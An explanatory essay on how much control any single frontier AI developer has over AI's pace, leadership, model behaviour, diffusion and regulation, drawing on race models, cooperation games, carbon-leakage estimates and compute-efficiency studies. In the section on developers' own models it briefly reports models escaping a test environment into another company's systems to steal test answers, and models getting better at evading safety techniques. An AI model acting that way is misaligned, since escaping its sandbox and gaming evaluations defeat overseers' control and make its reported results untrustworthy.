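# How much of AI's trajectory any single developer actually controls

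## What it means for one developer to control AI's course

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a handful of companies qualify. Most of their leaders believe both that how their own company builds AI matters a great deal and that no company could slow the field by itself.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called AI's progress "inexorable" but thought people could still change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described Anthropic and OpenAI, the rival he had left to found Anthropic, as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in doing things two different ways. OpenAI's position is similar. It lists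 safeguards it adopted for its own models, such as stronger isolation for research systems, but it also wrote in a June 2026 policy blueprint that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI.

The second view has wide support among staff. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The text, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing all frontier development. A month earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued that one lab could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change which lab leads.

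The two views can both be true, but both are also convenient for the companies, since the first helps them recruit and the second gives them a reason to keep going. Both therefore need checking against something other than the companies' word. Some people reject the second view. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced, argued that the top lab could stop the frontier from advancing by giving everyone else its best model and not using that model for its own frontier research. That would work only until another lab overtook the leader, and a runner-up with full use of the leader's model would be well placed to do so.

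### The developers and what they need

At the end of 2026 the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, narrows the field to Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, by contrast, dozens of companies build competitive models, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered only in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul concludes that China has "no single point of failure" and would still be at the frontier even if one or two of its developers made serious mistakes.

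All of these companies depend on things they do not own. They need chips and the electricity to run them. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but allows that chip fabrication, grid expansion or the speed of connections between machines could be the main limit on it. The companies also need capital on a scale with few precedents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale and counted $131 billion in hand against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A month later, Parekh put the commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. A company that has committed to spend six times its cash has to keep its customers buying and its investors willing to fund it, even if it would prefer a different pace of development.

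A developer also has to keep its researchers, who can leave and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. Governments can also restrict its models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Governments are customers as well. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

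### Five parts of a trajectory

AI's trajectory has at least five parts: the pace at which new capabilities appear, who leads, how each developer's own models behave, how fast capabilities spread, and what rules governments adopt. One developer can have strong control over one of these and almost none over another.

A little arithmetic shows why pace is hard to hold down. Suppose that developers 1 to *n* would reach some capability on dates T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. The capability first exists on the earliest of those dates:

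T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose the leading developer would reach a capability in January and the runner-up in April. If the leader stops, the capability arrives three months later. If the leader speeds up by six months, it arrives six months sooner. If the fifth-place developer shuts down, the date doesn't change. So a single company has more power to speed up the frontier than to slow it down, at least if the developers' dates are independent. But they aren't entirely independent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. In that case, the runner-up's date slips along with the leader's, and the leader's restraint delays the capability by more than the example suggests.

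The same arithmetic gives a different result when applied to which developer leads. A developer can give up the lead whenever it likes, but whether it can take the lead depends on how fast the others are moving.

A developer has the most control over its own models. Rivals can't block its training runs, so the limits on that control are mostly technical, but they are serious enough that a developer may not get the behaviour it wants. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that its models had become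 better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

As with pace, a single developer has lopsided control over how widely AI capabilities spread. It can make a capability widely available by publishing its model's parameters, and it cannot undo this. If it withholds the model instead, the capability stays scarce only until somebody else releases an equivalent.

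A developer's influence over rules is the hardest part of its control to measure, because legislators write the rules but developers supply much of the information and some of the wording. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes stating policy positions as a responsibility of the companies that build AI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has said that OpenAI helped to shape the language of the staff petition. By November 2026, there were many proposed rules for developers to influence. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set national minimum standards.

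### Three layers of cause

Behind each of these parts lie causes of three kinds, and it helps to think of them as layers around the company.

A developer has the most direct control over its own choices about what to train, what to test, what to release and to whom. Even these choices involve several decision-makers and depend partly on who they are. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. Under the arrangements described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board, while a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

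The outcome of a developer's dealings with rivals, regulators and suppliers also depends on how they respond. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to the standard model in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. A contributor to Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages rival labs from cooperating, even on safety.

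Exogenous trends, the outermost layer, are developments that a given developer's choices hardly affect, such as falling chip prices or the state of the power grid. Which trends count as exogenous depends on the developer, since a company with $800 billion of orders helps determine the price of computing that a start-up has to accept.

Real events usually involve more than one layer. OpenAI chose to release its model GPT-5.6 in 2026, but officials then made the company delay the full rollout and split access into restricted tiers. Nolan reports that they did so because they judged the model's capabilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI's release date therefore depended partly on what Anthropic had built some weeks before.

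### Influence, replaceability and credit

A developer controls AI's course to the extent that it has counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened if it hadn't. The more replaceable a developer is, meaning the more that others would do the same thing at about the same time in its absence, the smaller its influence. Contribution is a separate concept that refers only to who did the thing.

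Suppose developer A announces a result on 1 March, developer B would have reached it independently on 22 March, and nobody else would have reached it for another eighteen months. A deserves credit for the result, but A brought the date forward by only three weeks, because B would have reached it then anyway. B had no influence on the date, since removing B alone changes nothing. Removing both would delay the result by a year and a half, far more than the sum of their separate influences. This is the main reason why "no single company can slow the field" and "these companies together set its pace" can both be accurate.

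Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much later the discovery would have come if only one of them had been looking. Their control over disclosure is clearer. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, whereas another finder might have published or sold the same mathematics.

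A company may therefore be replaceable in its effect on when something happens, but much less so in its effect on what form it takes. Amodei makes this kind of claim when he compares AI to a bus that can be steered but not stopped. The claim is plausible for matters like safeguards and disclosure, where a company acts on its own products, and weaker where competition pushes every developer towards the same form.

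A developer's responsibility for harm is separate from its influence on AI's course. A company that releases a dangerous model three weeks before a rival would have is still responsible for the harm its model does. The fact that someone else would have done it means the company had less influence, but it does little to excuse the company. Conversely, an accidental fire at a chip factory could delay the whole field without anyone being to blame.

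### Moving a date and changing a rate

Influence on pace comes in two sizes. A developer may shift a date once, by releasing something early, or it may change the rate at which the field advances. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. At the old rate four doublings take 28 months and at the new one 16, a difference of 12 months. Over eight doublings the difference is 24 months, and it goes on growing. A one-off gain of three months, by contrast, is worth three months at every later milestone, and less than that if the next step was waiting for new chips anyway. (The doubling figures describe models in general, so they leave open who or what caused the acceleration.)

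The distinction between a head start and a faster rate of progress may be getting blurrier. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and Mowshowitz reads the company as expecting to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, a few months' head start could compound into a lasting difference in how fast developers progress, unless rivals soon get equally useful models.

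### What the evidence can measure

Nobody gets to observe the world in which a developer did otherwise. Researchers have to approach it indirectly, and each route leaves something out.

| Kind of evidence | What it can measure | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models of races | How incentives change with the number of rivals, the size of a lead or the cost of safety | The size of any real company's influence, unless someone supplies realistic numbers |
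| Statistical decompositions of model performance | How far performance goes with computing power, shared knowledge or a developer's own methods | What rivals would have invented in that developer's absence |
| Catch-up times | The months between one developer reaching a level and another reaching it | Whether the follower would have arrived as soon without a leader to copy |
| Market data on chips, power and money | How large a buyer one developer is, and which shortages it shares with everyone | What others would do with the resources it gave up |
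| Episodes in which one developer moved first or held back | What rivals and governments did next | Whether they were about to do it anyway |
| Histories of other technologies | How similar contests ended, sometimes decades later | How closely AI resembles them |

Some of the errors are biased in known directions. If followers copy leaders, catch-up times make the leader look more replaceable than it was, because the follower would have taken longer without the leader's example. Famous episodes tend to overstate the leader's influence, since people remember the launches that rivals rushed to answer and forget the ones that rivals ignored.

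## What economic models of technology races predict

Economists have modelled races to invent since the 1970s, and the simplest race needs only one number for each firm. Suppose that a firm succeeds at a constant rate *h*, so that a rate of 0.1 a year gives it roughly a one-in-ten chance in any year, however long it has already been trying. If the firms' luck is independent, their rates add up:

expected wait for the first success = 1 / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

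If five firms each have a success rate of 0.1 a year, their total rate is 0.5 and the expected wait is two years. If one firm leaves, the total falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to two and a half years. But if the other four each raise their effort by a quarter, bringing their individual rates to 0.125, the total returns to 0.5 and the expected wait to two years.

If each firm's date of success were fixed in advance, the fifth-place firm could close without affecting who developed the technology first or when. When success depends partly on luck, that firm might have finished first, so its exit matters in proportion to its chance of success in any given period.

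Leakage is the share of one developer's restraint that disappears because others do more. In the simple race it is

L = (rise in the other firms' total rate) / (cut in the restrained firm's rate)

In the example, leakage (L) is 0.1 / 0.1, or 100%. If the other four had raised their effort by only a tenth, L would be 40%, and the exit would still delay the first success by a little over three months. Leakage is negative if the others slow down too. It can also exceed 100%, in which case restraint makes the first success come sooner.

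### Why rivals may speed up or slow down

Two classic papers reach opposite conclusions about how rivals react because they make different assumptions about when firms pay for research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays up front for a given success rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The more rivals a firm has, the more likely one of them is to win before its own spending pays off, so each firm spends less. The first success still comes sooner with more firms, because a new firm adds more than the others cut. Conversely, when one firm drops out, the rest spend more but not enough to fill the gap, so leakage, the share of the lost effort that rivals replace, is between zero and 100%.

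A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled the same race but had firms keep paying most of the costs until one of them wins. Extra rivals shorten how long each firm expects to pay, so each works harder. When one drops out, the others ease off. Leakage is therefore negative, and the delay is longer than it would be if only the departing firm's effort were lost.

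Suppose that doubling a firm's success rate costs four times as much, that firms discount future money at 5% a year, and that the prize is just large enough for five firms to settle at a success rate of 0.1 a year each. If one firm exits, the other four settle at about 0.108 with up-front costs, which makes the wait 2.31 years and leakage about 32%. With running costs, they settle at about 0.097, the wait is 2.57 years, and leakage is about −11%. In both cases, leakage is far below the 100% that would cancel the exit.

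AI development has both up-front and running costs, and only the running costs stop when another firm wins. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy more than $1.6 trillion of computing power between them, and they will presumably have to pay most of that no matter who reaches a given capability first, as in Loury's model. Salaries, electricity and short-term rentals are closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's model. Loury's model looks like the better fit for the next few years, which suggests modest positive leakage.

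That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Both papers compare a race that starts with five firms to one that starts with four, but a real developer would withdraw midway, when its rivals have already placed their orders and may be unable to add much. On the other hand, rivals could expand by hiring its researchers and renting its chips, which neither model allows for.

### Racing by cutting safety

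The worst these firms can do is waste money by duplicating each other's work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of disaster. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

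A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the two are equal:

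s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

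More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the five-team risk in the top row from 60% to 20%.

In the model, a race is safer when teams don't know one another's capabilities, because nobody finds out that it is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a leader takes less care when the runner-up is close behind.

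In the model, one team's caution also does little to reduce the overall risk unless the other teams respond to it. If one of the five teams in the top row, each with a safety level of 0.4, switches to complete safety, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%. If the other four change nothing, the overall risk falls only from 60% to 58%. If they respond as though the careful team had left the race, they raise their own safety to 0.5 and the risk falls to just under 50%.

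### When developers cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when rivals would hold to a common standard of safety. All three were then at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and companies can do that while competing on everything else. A company receives *a* if both sides cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners while its rival cooperates, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

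p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose the payoffs are *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cutting corners pays 1 more whatever the rival does, so even complete trust in the rival doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. If the threat of lawsuits lowers *c* to 2, the company should cooperate whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the payoff from cooperating alone, *b*, also rises to 0.5, the company should cooperate whenever it puts that chance above one in three.

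Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation from this inequality: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others, and a worse outcome when everybody cuts corners. They expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a company then has more to gain if it stops cooperating. Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum safety standard.

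A single developer controls few of the variables in these models. It can't set its rivals' payoffs, but it can let them see what it is doing, which may make them think it is more likely to cooperate. Repeated interaction also helps, because companies can reward each other for cooperating and retaliate when one doesn't. But if AI progress becomes very fast, there may be too few interactions for this to work.

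### One release is enough

Some decisions go wrong even among developers who all want the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any one of *N* agents can take and none can prevent. Each agent estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has probability *p* of misjudging it, the probability that somebody goes ahead is

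P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and agents' estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent then wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The risk rises even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

Publishing a model's parameters is an action of this kind. If five developers hold equivalent models and one promises never to publish, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58% to 50%, but it rises to 100% if one of them decides to publish. When an action needs everyone's agreement, such as an industry-wide pause, the most pessimistic party decides instead, because a single refusal can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

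"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that each agent become less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to a vote. An agent who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the paper's model, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse doesn't apply to rational agents, since they would make this correction. That is right, but companies can still fall into the curse through bad habits. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues answer partly that people remember the successes. A better precedent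 for publishing a model's parameters may be Thomas Austin's import of a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, since neither can be taken back.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, whereas in the papers on safety-cutting and release, everyone decides once. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm can at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

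When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the two strategies compared. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. In pacing, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond safety, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms could race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose, for example, that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Two evenly matched firms that keep pace with safety then give up 5% a year of growth, so they are better off doing this together once the risk from racing exceeds 5% a year. Each firm might still not hold back, because either could gain by pulling ahead. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour keeping pace with safety.

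Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use information only to learn that the race is close, while firms that keep adjusting can also use it to detect cheating. AI companies adjust all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to whether they should disclose their capabilities.

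Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race among three labs. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that delays gives safety research more time, and the question is how much an extra month must reduce the danger before the lab will accept it. If a common rule binds all the labs, the answer is the monthly discount rate *r*. For a lab that is racing it is

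N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is *N* times the common rule's figure because each lab counts only one *N*th of the danger that its speed creates. The second comes from the contest for the market, and it is much the larger. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so the racing lab demands a reduction of about 8.3% a month, and the common rule only 0.25%. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the probability is 6%.

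When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two remain unconstrained, those two cut the share of their computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. Leakage is negative, meaning the other labs' response adds to the first lab's restraint instead of offsetting it. But the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one lab achieves 28% to 30% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

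In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can make its rivals either slow down or speed up. When one of three labs drops back, the chance of winning rises from a third towards a half for each of the others. Each then has more reason to hurry, because a head start shifts its odds by more, but also more reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. On balance, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one lab makes the others go faster.

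When labs are required to spend more on safety, they offset part of the benefit by doing more research. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs respond to the lower danger by raising research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability falls to 4%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chooses κ so that the labs race at the assumed speed. So none of these figures is a forecast, and the model can't be evidence that labs race because of the prize. It is better evidence that one lab's restraint has a limited effect even when rivals react helpfully, because the other two labs still produce their share of the danger.

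Smaller changes to the set-up can make racing much less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, and finds that racing is worth more when the technology is more predictable. If the countries are level and the outcome is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1 on the model's scale), racing against a rival that has stopped raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. At an uncertainty of 1, the chance rises only to 54%, a small gain for the added risk.

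A company's reason to be careful also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated game in which language models play the companies. An unsafe move earns 1.5 units of progress and a safe one earns 1, but each unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Only the company that took the risk suffers that loss. Each company has less reason to be careful when a catastrophe would hit everybody, since its rivals' risks can harm it however careful it is.

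### A comparison with carbon leakage

Nobody has measured leakage among AI developers, but economists have measured it for countries that cut carbon emissions when others don't. Leakage is again the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. For example, a carbon price makes domestic steel more expensive, so some production moves to countries without a carbon price.

In *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund study, Misch and Wingender (2021) used differences in energy prices across 38 countries and 21 sectors to estimate each country's leakage rate. They found that a 10% rise in a sector's energy price is associated with a fall of about 5% in its domestic emissions and about 3% in the carbon embodied in its exports. The average leakage rate is 25%, so cutting 100 tons at home adds 25 abroad. Large economies have the lowest rates, at 7% for the United States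 and 14% for China, while Norway's is 42%.

Modelling studies of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, give a similar average. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found mean leakage of 27% across 25 studies, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. Leakage falls by nearly 5 percentage points for every additional tenth of world emissions a scheme covers. In one study the paper cites, leakage through lost competitiveness from European climate policy would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined.

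Estimates vary widely even for a single country. Misch and Wingender put Denmark's leakage rate at 24%, but Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart's *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) puts it at around 70% for a national carbon tax, using a model that includes the European Union's climate policies.

In the five-firm race, where one firm's exit would otherwise cause a six-month delay, leakage of 25% reduces the delay to about four months, and leakage of 70% reduces it to six weeks. It is hard to say which leakage rate is closer to the rate for AI. A frontier developer holds a large share of its industry, so it resembles the United States more than Denmark. But a steelmaker needs years to build a plant abroad, while many of an AI company's customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, although the rival would still need chips to serve them.

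The type of policy also matters. An OECD study, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, finds that carbon taxes and emissions trading increase the emissions embodied in imports, whereas support for clean technology tends to reduce them. Cheap clean technology spreads because other countries want it. Similarly, rivals may adopt a cheap safety method that one developer publishes, even though they would not slow down just because that developer did.

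### One prize, one finish line, identical firms

The race models mostly assume a large reward for being first. In Loury's race the winner takes everything, but several companies now sell competing AI models. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its customers. The results depend heavily on this assumption. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. When κ, which sets the size of this advantage, is halved, the labs take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If every lab published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in the model the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, so some of the competition remains.

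In most of the models, the race also ends when somebody wins. AI companies release one system and start on the next, which Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race. Companies in such a race still have reason to hurry, especially when they are close together, but one that falls behind can catch up. Askell and colleagues cite earlier research that found that perpetual races tend to collapse into a monopoly, and that a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. In a perpetual race, a rival's reaction to a pause would depend on how long it expected the pause to last.

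The assumption that firms are identical is the most misleading one for a question about any single developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who each fear that the other will strike first. It assumes that they are symmetric and learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and it lists both simplifications among its limitations. If the five firms in the simple race instead have rates of 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 a year, the expected wait is still two years. It grows by one month if the smallest firm leaves, but doubles to four years if the largest does. The other four would then have to double their combined effort to cancel the delay, and they might well progress more slowly than before if they had been learning from the leader's models.

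## Statistical estimates of what makes models better

In the race models, a developer matters more if it has a better chance of success than its rivals, but the models take that chance as given. How replaceable the developer is depends partly on where that chance comes from. If good AI models come mostly from the amount of computation used in training, any company with enough chips could take another's place. If they come from methods that only one company knows, its rivals would have to work out those methods before they could replace it.

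Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how far language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, vary with training compute, release date and the company that trained the model. They used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The variation associated with the company is the company effect, or "secret sauce".

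### How the study divides up a score

The equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%. The conversion accounts for the 100% limit on scores, which makes each extra point harder to gain near the top.

On the right, β₀ is a constant and *c* is training compute, which Mertens and colleagues calculate as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. They estimate the slope β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, and represents progress shared by all developers. Each major developer has its own company effect, ν. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual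 model.

Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

M = 10^(δ/β)

For the last period δ is 0.69, which makes *M* about 7.5. This means a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to reach the same score. Oddly, δ was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024.

By the same conversion, Microsoft and Nvidia are about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same company also differ a great deal. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. The gap is 186-fold on a mathematics test.

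Some of the efficiency of small models comes from training on other models' outputs. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned heavily from text that other models had written, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into those models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an early example of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute.

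Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Companies with good methods may also train large models, so the answer depends on which factor enters the calculation first. The decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone would explain 40% of the variation, company alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 20 if it enters second, so its share is 30%. Company adds 30 or 10, so its share is 20%.

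Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, and 47% is specific to individual models. The main estimate of company effects is 14–18%, but it reaches 34% in one of the samples limited to major developers' models of similar size. Shared progress explains 3–10%.

### How much of the frontier is compute

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from a different calculation, which compares the top-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30%), with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (85%). GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. At 0.79 log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, the predicted rise is 2.9, which is more than the actual rise of 2.5.

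The slope of 0.79 is an average over a sample of 809 models, 687 of them from minor developers. For the 61 larger models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.47. Those models are closer to the frontier, and the coefficients estimated from them give a quite different breakdown of the same rise.

| Source of the rise, in log-odds | Coefficients from all 809 models | Coefficients from 61 larger models |
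|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Company effect | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (rounded) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the right-hand column, compute is still the largest item, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the rise instead of more than all of it. Shared progress is equivalent to about 51 times more compute, rather than 7.5 times, because each tenfold increase in compute has a smaller effect.

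The 5,000-fold growth is also doubtful at both ends. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 70B came out. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 25 times Llama's, so compute at the true frontier grew much less than 5,000-fold. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues rely on a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10²⁶. If the estimate is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 would look inefficient for its size, as it does in the table. But it may really have been inefficient. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, says its release was widely seen as disappointing.

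Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. This made DeepSeek V3 the last top model, and compute was again the largest contributor, at 1.5. But they put DeepSeek V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what their formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, and counting only those gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

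Compute was probably the largest reason that top scores rose in these years, but an 80–90% share looks too high. Methods mattered more away from the frontier, by the study's own estimates. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop.

### Where shared progress comes from

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including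 the switch to the modern architecture, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

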